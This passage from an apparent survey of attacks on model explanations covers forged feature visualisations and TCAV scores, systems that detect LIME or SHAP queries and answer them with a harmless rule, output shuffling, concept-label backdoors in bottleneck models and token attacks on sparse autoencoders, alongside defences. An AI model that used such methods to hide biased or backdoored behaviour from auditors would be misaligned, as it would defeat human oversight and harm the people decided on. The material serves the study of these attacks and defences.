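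Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar result without adding circuits. They fine-tuned the weights so that, in the region where the search begins, the neuron's gradient points towards a picture the adversary chose. For example, suppose the image is a single pixel with value x, and the neuron's response far from the data is −(x − 0.8)²/2. The slope is then 0.8 − x. A search that starts at 0 and moves by half the slope each time goes to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and ends up at 0.8 whatever the neuron normally detects.

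Kim and colleagues recommended using DeepDream to check what a concept activation vector represents. But DeepDream also follows gradients to produce its image, so a user who doubts the model can't rely on that check alone.

### What retraining could do to TCAV

Heo, Anders, Dimanov, Noppel and their colleagues attacked feature attributions. TCAV also uses gradients, but only the slope along the CAV, which limits what an adversary can do.

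An example is a layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, where a₂ is 0 for every class image and the class score is 0.5a₁. If the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones average (1, 0), the CAV is (2, 1). S(x) is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 for every class image, so the TCAV score is 1. The adversary changes the later layers so that the class score becomes 0.5a₁ − 10a₂. Every class image keeps its score because its a₂ is 0, but S(x) becomes 1 − 10 = −9 and the TCAV score falls to 0.

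This works because a step from a class image towards the concept leaves the region that the class images occupy. If the CAV were (2, 0) and the class images filled an interval along a₁, the adversary couldn't alter S(x) without altering the scores of those images. The adversary's change also lowers the class score of any other image with a positive a₂, including most of the concept images. A test set of animal photographs may not contain such images, in which case accuracy would not reveal the change.

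An adversary could also retrain the earlier layers to change how they represent the concept images but not the class images. This would have the same effect as token pushing without altering any concept images. Both approaches are theoretical, and they may be harder to carry out in real networks because concept images and class images share many features. Backdoors in concept bottleneck models work differently because those models compute concepts as part of each prediction.

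### Training a model to match approved explanations

Heo's frame attack rewards a model for producing explanation maps that match a mask drawn by the adversary. Developers who want a model to ignore the background can use almost the same objective with an expert's outline of the object as the mask, as in a method by Chefer and colleagues. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that such training may forge explanations by accident.

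The function s(x) from the gender example shows how a penalty on background slopes can fail. Suppose that x₁ is 1 when a picture contains a cow and x₂ is 1 when it contains grass, and that the two always occur together in the training data. A model that outputs s(x₂) has learned to detect grass, yet its slope in x₂ is 0 for every training picture, so it satisfies the penalty. A model that outputs x₁ also satisfies it and gives the same answers on the training data.

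A picture of a cow on a beach distinguishes the two models, because the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Developers who use this kind of training therefore need test data in which the object and the background vary independently.

### Projecting explanations onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of an explanation that the data don't determine. At each input, the user estimates the directions in which nearby real data vary and projects the gradient onto them. In the first example, only the x₁ direction remains, and both models get the explanation (3, 0).

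The projection also shows that the bank's model relies mainly on gender. In the data, income and tax can change only together, in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Projecting the manipulated weights for gender, income and tax (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), the same result as projecting the original weights.

With images, the user has to estimate the directions. Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours, which worked for simple pictures of digits and clothes. The neighbours in CIFAR-10 were too far apart, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

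They also let the adversary train against the projected explanations directly, and these were considerably harder to forge than unprojected ones, although the evidence comes from small images. The protection is only as good as the estimated directions. The projection also hides real sensitivities to unusual inputs, which a user worried about adversarial examples may want to see. It does not protect against a dual backdoor that changes the prediction, because the theorem assumes that both models give the same outputs.

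### Inspecting and repairing the weights

Inspecting the weights works for the bank's linear model but is much harder for a deep network. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an original and a manipulated ResNet50, hoping that the manipulated one would be more fragile. Both networks lost accuracy in much the same way, and the misleading explanations survived. Adversarial training, which protected explanations against input perturbations, did not prevent this attack either. They manipulated an adversarially trained network while continuing its adversarial training.

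Further training on clean data may not repair the model. In 3x₁ + 100x₂, the training signal for the second weight is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in every row, so the weight would stay at 100. A penalty on large weights would shrink it, as would adding a little noise to x₂ during training. Noppel mentions a defence by Kadir and colleagues in which the victim replaces parts of the model after receiving it. Noppel also reports that Fang and Choromanska tried several established backdoor defences on their own explanation backdoors, with mixed success.

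Using several explanation methods makes the adversary's task harder but not impossible. Noppel fooled the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM together by including all three in the training objective, though accuracy on triggered images fell to about 80% in the version of the attack meant to preserve predictions. Adding noise to inputs weakened the backdoor only at ten times the noise level at which accuracy on clean images began to fall.

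The evidence on SmoothGrad is mixed. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet to forge its maps convincingly. Noppel's backdoor lost only about 2 points on CIFAR-10 when he included SmoothGrad in the objective. The datasets, networks and goals differ, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

### Certifying explanations against weight changes

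A certificate for this setting would limit how far a change in the weights can move an explanation. This is easy when the size of the weight changes is limited. For example, if no weight in a linear model changes by more than 0.01, no entry of the gradient does either. But an adversary who supplies the whole model has no reason to stay within such a limit. Requiring the model to give the same outputs on real data does not help, because Anders and colleagues proved that models meeting this requirement can have almost any gradient.

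Averaged gradients allow a more useful bound. Suppose that two models' outputs differ by at most B for all inputs, including noisy ones, and that the user averages gradients over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The averaged slopes for any feature can then differ by at most about

0.8 × B/σ,

whatever the weights are. With B = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.08. The models 3x₁ and 3x₁ + 100x₂ fail the condition, because a typical noise value of 0.1 in x₂ makes their outputs differ by 10. To keep the outputs close, the adversary would have to confine the steep slope to a tiny region, where averaging removes it.

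The bound requires a trusted model for comparison, which an outside auditor rarely has. It is also too loose for many images, where the slope for a single pixel may already be smaller than 0.08. In practice, the auditor could only sample noisy inputs, and those samples might never trigger a backdoor.

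## Systems that recognise the explainer and answer it differently

A system's owner can make its explanations misleading without retraining the model. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial inputs. The owner can add a program that recognises these inputs and answers them with a different rule, while real people still get biased decisions. The explanations can then mislead an auditor, or an applicant who wants to know why the system rejected her.

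### A harmless rule for artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined a biased rule f with a harmless rule ψ. Their system answers an input x with

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

An ordinary classifier decides which rule applies. To build it, the owner takes a sample of real rows, makes altered copies in the way the explainer would, and trains a random forest to tell the two apart. For LIME, the owner adds random noise to every feature. For SHAP, the owner replaces some values with values from background data, so a copy might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The owner needs no warning of an audit because the system checks every input.

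Slack and colleagues tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only the sensitive feature, which was race for the defendants, the share of white residents for the communities and gender for the applicants. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race for the first two datasets, and the size of loan payments relative to income for the third. The table labels the harmless rule's features as decoys, and its middle columns give the share of test cases in which the sensitive feature still ranked first.

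| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with biased rule on real cases, attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0% | 16% | 33% | 91% |
| Communities | 0% | 0% | 29% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | at most 9% | 15% | not tested | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the system agreed with the biased rule on every real case. The attack on SHAP was less precise because the detector misclassified some real people as artificial inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the SHAP attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) and got 97% to 99% agreement for the communities, so the original 75% may depend on how the detector was set up.

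SHAP is harder to fool because its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person being explained and its average output. That person is a real case, so the biased rule determines part of the difference. When there were two decoy features, the harmless rule predicted 1 only if exactly one of them was 1. Neither decoy could account for the output alone, and SHAP spread the credit more widely.

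Systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

### How much of the bias the explainer still sees

Suppose that LIME sends 1,000 queries and the detector recognises 950 of them, independently of the sensitive feature. Let that feature have weight w in the biased rule and no weight in the harmless one. Its average effect over all the queries is

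(50 × w + 950 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.05w,

so a fitted linear explanation retains about 5% of its true weight. A decoy retains 95% of its own. For the sensitive feature to rank first, its true weight would have to be more than 19 times the decoy's.

The calculation assumes that all queries count equally and that the features vary independently. LIME, however, gives more weight to queries close to the input being explained, which are also the hardest to distinguish from real data. If each of the 50 unrecognised queries counted four times as much as the others, the explanation would retain 200/1,150, or 17%, of the weight.

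The sensitive feature's weight falls steadily as the detector improves, but its rank can change abruptly. In the example with equal weights, the decoy overtakes it once the detector recognises more than half of the queries. Slack and colleagues found that LIME's explanations changed sharply when the detector's F1 score passed about 0.8. SHAP's explanations started to change at about 0.45, but the detector had to be very accurate to hide race completely.

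### Queries that resemble real data

The detector would be useless if the explainer's queries had the same distribution as real data. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three methods that weaken the attack by making the queries more like real data. Neighbourhood SHAP takes its reference data from people similar to the one being explained. EMaP perturbs inputs at right angles to the data manifold, which preserves the shape of the data better. CLIME lets an expert rule out impossible combinations, but it needs discrete data and hand-written rules. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) also proposes more realistic sampling.

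Another proposal is to fill in SHAP's missing features with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features constructed so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A row with some knockoff values then has the same distribution as a real row, so the detector cannot tell them apart. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights but needs enough real data to estimate the distribution, and the detector can use errors in that estimate to recognise the altered rows.

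Realistic queries also change what the explanation means. If two features always have the same value, realistic queries can't vary one without the other, so SHAP may give credit to a feature that the model never uses. An auditor looking for proxies for race may welcome this, but it could mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses. Laberge and colleagues note that most methods in the SHAP library break the correlations between features, and that their attack, which selects biased reference data, works only on such methods.

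### Detecting the switch between rules

Carmichael and Scheirer's defence looks for signs that two rules are at work. The auditor sends the system a set of real cases and stores its answers. For any new input, the auditor finds the nearest stored cases and calculates

distance to those with the other answer / (distance to those with the other answer + distance to those with the same answer).

If cases with the same answer are 1 unit away and cases with the other answer are 3 units away, the score is 3/4. Reversing the distances gives 1/4, which makes the answer look suspicious. The auditor then compares the scores for real cases with those for the explainer's queries. A large difference suggests that the system treats them differently.

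| Data | LIME, honest system | LIME, attack | SHAP, honest system | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Loan applicants | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME it has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. An honest system for defendants scores almost the same as a dishonest one for communities, so an auditor with only one system to judge would struggle to choose the right threshold in advance.

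The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding suspicious queries and drawing new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly the explanations ranked the features that the system really used. For SHAP on the loan data, the attack lowered this measure from 0.24 to 0.12, and the defence raised it to 0.27.

The auditor needs only the system's final decisions and some representative data of their own. A tenth of the defendants' data worked almost as well as the full set, but the detection score became stable only with more than 1,000 altered copies of each case, so the auditor needs many queries. The experiments used Slack and colleagues' original attack. An owner who expected this defence could make the switch less noticeable by choosing a harmless rule, such as one about postcodes, that agrees with the biased rule for most people.

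### Reordering the outputs

In Slack and colleagues' attack, the model's owner needs real data to train the detector. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes an attack for someone who only distributes or hosts a model and has no such data. The system receives data on a batch of people, scores them normally and then reassigns the scores among them according to a protected feature, such as gender. In the most extreme version, called dominance, every man receives a higher score than every woman.

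| Applicant | Honest score | Score after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Man B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Woman C | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Man D | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The average is 0.7 in both columns, and Shapley values depend only on such averages. When the calculation sets everyone's gender to the explained person's, the system has nobody to favour and doesn't change the scores. When gender varies, the system reorders the scores without changing their average. Fixing gender therefore never changes the average, so its exact Shapley value is 0.

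Common SHAP software approximates this calculation and often detects the attack. On the German credit data, the honest model used only the loan rate. After a dominance attack on everyone, gender ranked first in 67.1% of explanations. When Yuan and Dasgupta reordered only the top 15%, that share fell to 1.7%. Part of the decrease probably reflects the model accurately, because gender no longer affected most people's scores. The attack still matters if only the highest scorers get a loan.

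They also combined different kinds of reordering in a model that predicts diabetes. A hypothetical auditor rejected any model in which a protected feature ranked in the top ten or had an attribution above 0.05. This rule caught only one type of combination. A group fairness test caught another, and three types passed both tests, although the fairness test allowed a large drop of 0.5.

Yuan and Dasgupta suggest consistency checks as a defence. In the example, woman A would score 0.9 if the auditor submitted her alone but 0.6 in the batch. The auditor needs only queries to run this check. It is less conclusive for a system that ranks people, because a score may then legitimately depend on who else is in the batch.

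### Explanations from a remote service

In the cases so far, the auditor runs the explainer, but an ordinary applicant usually receives both the decision and the explanation from the same company and can't inspect how either was produced. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes.

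The company first makes its discriminatory decision. It then constructs a second rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision for this person. If the original rule is a decision tree, the company can do this by removing each question about a forbidden feature and keeping the branch that the person would have followed. The company's explanation accurately describes this second rule, which it invented after the decision.

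A single answer can never expose this, because the company can choose any legitimate rule that gives the same decision. For any person, half of all possible legitimate rules give a yes and half give a no, since each rule has an opposite that gives the other decision.

Comparing several answers can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer blames white shoes for turning someone away but admits someone else in white shoes, his explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan look for two people who are the same in every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. At least one such pair must exist if the company discriminates, because otherwise the legitimate features alone would determine every decision.

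To find out how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and exchanged sensitive features between 50 real profiles. If a fraction p of pairs is contradictory, the chance of finding at least one among n independent pairs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They report needing between 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but by this formula those numbers correspond to 99.9%. The table gives both.

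| Features exchanged | Contradictory pairs | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

These networks depended only slightly on the sensitive features. A system that decided by gender alone would contradict itself on the first pair of profiles with different genders, unless it recognised them as a test. But hundreds of queries are too many for one applicant, and the company can limit or block them. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their results, or that researchers develop cryptographic proofs that an explanation comes from the rule that made the decision.

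Some deceptive explanations never produce a contradiction. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, give the example of a system that always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, with explanations to match. Nobody could detect this without knowing what the animals look like. They trained a detector on examples of true and deceptive explanations, and with enough knowledge of the subject it was more than 80% accurate. An auditor without labelled examples can train several models to imitate the system's decisions, then check whether the system's explanations differ from the imitations' explanations more than those differ from one another.

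### Whether people believe the explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested misleading explanations on experts in law and criminal justice. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote it as a list of if-then rules so that the experts could also judge it directly. Then they generated a second list to serve as its explanation. Their algorithm excluded race and gender, and favoured rules that matched the classifier's predictions and used features the experts would expect, such as earlier failures to appear in court.

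Such an explanation can predict the system's decisions accurately because features are correlated. If everyone in one neighbourhood belongs to the same ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does, a rule about the neighbourhood gives the same predictions as a rule about ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every prediction and still mislead, so checking how well it reproduces the decisions would not protect the reader.

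The experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the misleading explanation as when they saw the classifier's own rules. Since at most 100% could trust it after the misleading explanation, at most about 10% did so after seeing the real rules. The study is good evidence that professional knowledge does not protect people from a false account of which features a model uses. It compared the misleading explanation with full disclosure of the rules, which an applicant or auditor rarely gets.

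In their study of film reviews, Schneider and colleagues altered Grad-CAM explanations by removing selected words or randomly raising and lowering the importance of each word. The altered explanations also fooled people. The paper's abstract lists 200 participants, more than the 140 mentioned earlier.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a related effect for written explanations, based on an experiment where people rated the accuracy of statements with AI feedback. This is weaker evidence about LIME or SHAP, because a written argument can persuade in ways that a ranking of features can't.

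### Providers and recipients with opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that better explanation algorithms would not solve the problem. They accept that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has made its decision, help when everyone has the same goal, as when developers debug their own model. But when a bank rejects an applicant, she wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank wants to avoid giving her any.

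Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can choose among plausible explanations without cheating, because a complicated model has no single correct one. The bank can vary the explanation method, its settings, the model or the reference data. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, each naming a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. In a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for the same patient, even when their predictions matched.

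An outside examiner can check the explanations only with permission to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this permission should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, using data the examiner has chosen. In Slack and colleagues' attack, for example, the biased rule labelled every African American defendant as high risk and every other defendant as low risk. Comparing the decisions for real people from each group would have revealed this immediately, but LIME's explanations did not show it.

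The best reply is that an explanation can help the examiner decide where to look. *XAudit* (2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model depends on a given feature, and concludes that counterfactual explanations help greatly. In a linear classifier, for example, the nearest input with the opposite decision lies straight across the decision boundary, so the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights. If the weights for income, savings and gender are 2, 1 and 1, the nearest counterfactual changes all three features in that ratio. One honest counterfactual therefore reveals that the model uses gender, whereas Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment could involve thousands of pairs.

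The reply is weaker if the provider is dishonest. The bank could offer a more distant counterfactual that changes only income. The examiner could confirm with one query that a higher income would have reversed the decision, but this would not show that gender had no influence. To prove the counterfactual was not the nearest, the examiner would have to search for a closer counterfactual. Explanations can still save an examiner work if the law specifies exactly which explanation the provider must give and the examiner can test it.

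The complexity of the model also matters. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, even if the provider is honest and the algorithm is perfect. The examples in *XAudit* are linear classifiers and decision trees, which are much simpler. Bordt and colleagues recommend simple, interpretable models where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion.

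None of this helps an applicant who receives one explanation and cannot query the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that she can't use the explanation to contest the decision because it has no formal connection to the process that produced the decision. The paper also points out that data protection rights to an explanation, as usually worded, do not require the explanation to be faithful to the model.

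## Attacks on concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders

In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation does have a formal connection to the decision. The model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then computes the class from those predictions alone. In symbols, its output is

u(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a score for each concept and u turns the scores into a class. For a photograph of a bird, g might return 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "red beak". Users commonly read a score of 0.5 or more as "present", and the list of present concepts is the explanation. An expert who notices a wrong concept can correct it and let u compute the class again.

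### Concept labels as training data

To train such a model, developers need concept labels as well as class labels for the training inputs. They can train g first and then u (sequential training), or train both at once (joint training).

A concept bottleneck model's weights depend on its concept labels, so tampering with the labels can change predictions as well as explanations, unlike tampering with TCAV's positive examples. If an adversary deletes the label "striped" from every zebra picture in the training data, g learns not to predict stripes on zebras, and u learns to recognise zebras by their hooves and manes. The model may still be accurate, but its explanations are wrong. If the adversary instead deletes the label from a random half of the zebra pictures, g can't predict it reliably and u loses a useful input, so the predictions may suffer too.

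The labels also give some protection. *Birds look like cars* (2025) compares concept bottleneck models with prototype networks, which explain a prediction by comparing the input to examples learned in training. It argues that its attack on prototypes would not work on a bottleneck model, because the labels tie each concept to something specific. It predicts that an adversary would have more success with models whose concepts and labels are produced automatically.

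Another advantage is that a user can check concept predictions against trusted labels, for example by counting how often g predicts stripes in pictures that have none. A TCAV score cannot be checked this way. But the check only shows whether g recognises the concept in the pictures tested, which may not include any that an adversary has altered.

### Changing the concepts but not the class

An adversary can also leave the training data alone and perturb the input being explained. This can change the concept scores without changing the class, even though the class depends only on those scores. For example, suppose a model predicts "zebra" if the scores for stripes, hooves and mane add up to more than 1.5. The individual scores can change without affecting the prediction as long as their sum stays above 1.5.

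| Concepts erased | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | zebra |
| Stripes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | zebra |
| Stripes and hooves | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | zebra |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | not zebra |

The adversary can erase any two concepts because the remaining ones are enough to predict the class. The attack is also easier because u uses the exact scores, while the user sees only whether each score reaches 0.5. Lowering a score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the concept from the explanation but barely changes the sum.

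Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) described three attacks on concept bottleneck models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits them with the first study of adversarial inputs for these models. An erasure attack removes a concept that the model had reported, an introduction attack adds concepts that it had not reported, and a confounding attack does both. In all three, the adversary has white-box access and minimises or maximises the chosen concept scores, while a second term in the objective keeps the original class.

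Sinha and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of three datasets, leaving out those that the model had already got wrong. The first dataset contained handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten of which named the digit. The second, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), had 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The third contained knee X-rays with ten medical measurements, such as the size of bone spurs, which the model used to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed or, for the X-rays, the share of measurements that it changed by more than 2 units.

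| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the concepts removed at most 4% of them, so the adversary had to target the concepts. The introduction attack on birds added about a third as many concepts as there were originally, and the model still reported 92% of the original ones. The confounding attack on birds left a Jaccard similarity (the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.20 between the old and new lists. If both lists have the same length, they share only a third of their concepts.

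The medical case is the most worrying. A patient's grade could stay the same while the model's output showed a large bone spur that did not exist, which might lead to unnecessary treatment. The digit case is less convincing as a threat because a user would notice the contradiction if the model's output were "4" but the concept "is the number 4" were marked absent.

The perturbations were also larger than in many attacks on images. In bird images, a colour value could change by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1 (51/255), compared with 8/255 in token pushing. The erasure attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001 each, so its changes could not exceed 0.1.

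Sinha and colleagues attribute the attacks' weaker results after sequential training to g learning its concepts without influence from the class. Joint training can make concepts depend on irrelevant features that happen to predict the class, and an adversary can exploit those features. The confounding attack on X-rays was an exception, changing the measurements by 1.06 on average after sequential training and by 0.57 after joint training.

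Their defence is adversarial training with perturbations that make the concept predictions, not the class, as wrong as possible. In the hybrid version, the developer trains only g for the first half of training and then both parts together. The attacks on the defended models used fresh perturbations, which makes the low success rates more credible. For birds, the classification error rose from 19% with ordinary joint training to 28% with the hybrid defence. The defence also helped more against some attacks than others. For birds, the introduction attack still added 23% with the hybrid defence, compared with 31% for a hybrid model without it.

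*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) applies the same idea in a class-preserving concept attack on models that recognise unfamiliar classes from descriptions of their attributes.

### Whether a bottleneck makes predictions more robust

A concept bottleneck discards everything about the input except the concepts, so an attacker might find it harder to change the predicted class. One group of researchers found that the bottleneck did make this harder, while Sinha and colleagues emphasised the new opportunities for attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute the disagreement to different definitions of robustness, since one group measured changes in the class and the other measured changes in the concepts.

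One study compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on artificial images. The researchers perturbed the images either by slightly changing the image generator's numerical input or by switching named concepts on and off. On birds, the bottleneck model's predicted class changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every perturbation strength, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference for images with five switched concepts remained significant. On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, both kinds of model almost always predicted the same class as before. The perturbations were random, so these results are weak evidence of how either model would withstand a deliberate attack.

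Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that how far the model's concept scores moved predicted class changes better than how many concepts switched. This fits the zebra example, where a concept's score can cross 0.5 without changing the sum much.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measures how far the concept scores must move before the class changes. If u is linear, with weights w₁ for the predicted class and w₂ for a rival, the shortest move to the boundary between them has length

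(lead of the predicted class) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, trains the model to require a larger change in its concept scores before its prediction changes. On 15 bird species, it reportedly increased the required distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200 and reduced accuracy by 2.2%. The larger figure can't be the true minimum. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores are more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model still recognises several species, some change within that distance must alter its prediction. The result is poor evidence that SPECTRA prevents attacks, and an outsider would in any case have to change the scores by changing pixels.

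### Backdoors planted through concept labels

An adversary who can edit the training data can make a combination of concepts into a trigger. *CAT* (2024), short for "concept-level backdoor attack", introduced this idea, and *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The adversary picks some training images and, without changing the pixels, sets about 20 of their concept labels to fixed values and changes their class label to a target class. A model trained on this data should behave normally until those values appear together. The adversary does not need to control the training. Lai and colleagues consider this threat realistic because developers often get concept labels from crowdworkers or public lists.

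CAT uses the concepts that are least relevant to the target class, which makes the changes less conspicuous. Its successor, CAT+, adds one concept at a time, choosing the concept and value most strongly associated with the target class. The next table gives results for CUB and for Animals with Attributes (AwA), a dataset of animal photographs. Before the attack, the models were 80.7% accurate on CUB and 84.7% accurate on AwA. The last three columns give the share of test cases with the trigger that the model assigned to the target class.

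| Data | Training data poisoned | Accuracy without trigger, CAT+ | Random concepts | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 80.3% | 0.4% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| CUB | 5% | 78.8% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| CUB | 10% | 75.5% | 5.8% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| AwA | 2% | 82.9% | 1.6% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| AwA | 5% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| AwA | 10% | 77.0% | 9.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

CAT+ was much better than CAT on birds but not on AwA. Success also varied greatly with the target class. Some of CAT+'s success may not come from the backdoor, because 20 concept values associated with a class should push even an untampered model towards it. But success rose with the share of poisoned data, so the poisoning did contribute.

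These rates overstate what an outsider could achieve, because Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the concept scores, while an outsider can only submit an image. They then trained a second network to alter images so that g would predict the trigger. With 10% of the bird data poisoned, 53.3% of the altered images were classified as the target class, compared with 93.0% when the trigger was written directly into the scores. The altered images had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals.

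Training the second network requires access to the victim's model. An adversary with that access could also change the class with an ordinary adversarial example, without poisoning anything, so the backdoor's practical advantage is unclear.

### Detecting the poisoned labels

Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to use the concepts to pick out 30 poisoned cases mixed with 30 clean ones. The experts' F1 scores were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Three runs with GPT-4V, a model that can read images, scored between 0.61 and 0.65. Calling all 60 cases poisoned would score 0.67, so neither the experts nor the model showed any real ability to tell poisoned cases from clean ones.

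Counting the class labels would have revealed more. CUB has 200 species, so each makes up about 0.5% of the data. If an adversary moves another 2% of the data into the target class, that class becomes five times as common as the others. At 10%, it becomes 21 times as common. An adversary could avoid this imbalance by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, but the experiments mainly tested the version of the attack that changes class labels.

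The researchers also tried Neural Cleanse, an established defence that searches for the smallest pixel pattern that would make a model predict each class. A class with an unusually small pattern is suspicious. The defence flagged classes 16 and 44, but the target was class 0. This is unsurprising because the trigger was a combination of concepts and the training images contained no pixel pattern.

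*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents ConceptGuard, a defence designed for these backdoors. The developer groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. A trigger that uses concepts from only one group can directly mislead only one classifier. If five classifiers vote four to one, changing one vote in the majority leaves the result intact, but changing two reverses it. The defence can therefore guarantee the result when the trigger is small enough.

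A trigger of 20 concepts is likely to include concepts from most of the groups, so the guarantee would rarely cover the attacks in the table. The poisoned images also have the wrong class label in every group, which can affect even classifiers whose groups contain none of the trigger concepts. An early version of the defence still worked fairly well on bird images with 5% of the data poisoned. With three to six groups, CAT's success rate fell from 45% to between 12% and 31%, and CAT+'s fell from 90% to between 17% and 43%. The adversary in these tests did not adapt to the defence. An adversary who knew the groups could choose trigger concepts associated with the target class from each group.

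### Sparse autoencoders

In a bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training. A sparse autoencoder finds its own. It takes the activations h of a hidden layer and rewrites them as a few active features from a large learned dictionary:

z = φ(W h + b) and ĥ = D z + d.

The list z has one entry per feature, and the function φ sets most entries to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. A dictionary can contain more than 100,000 features, and a text may activate only a few dozen or a few hundred of them. People then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language".

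The names given to sparse autoencoder features are uncertain even without an attacker. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features of two image models with human-labelled concepts, then changed attributes of the input to check whether the matching features responded. Features in larger dictionaries could respond less consistently, so adding features does not necessarily make a dictionary easier to interpret.

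Sparsity might make small changes matter. Suppose φ keeps only the two strongest features, and three candidates have strengths 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0. If a change in the input moves them to 5.0, 4.0 and 4.1, the third feature replaces the second in the explanation, although no strength has changed by more than 0.1.

### Replacing one unit of text

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an adversary can change the features by editing the input. The adversary may replace or append one token (a unit of text such as a word or part of a word). It uses gradients to find promising replacements, then tries a few hundred per round and keeps the best, for 10 or 30 rounds depending on the goal.

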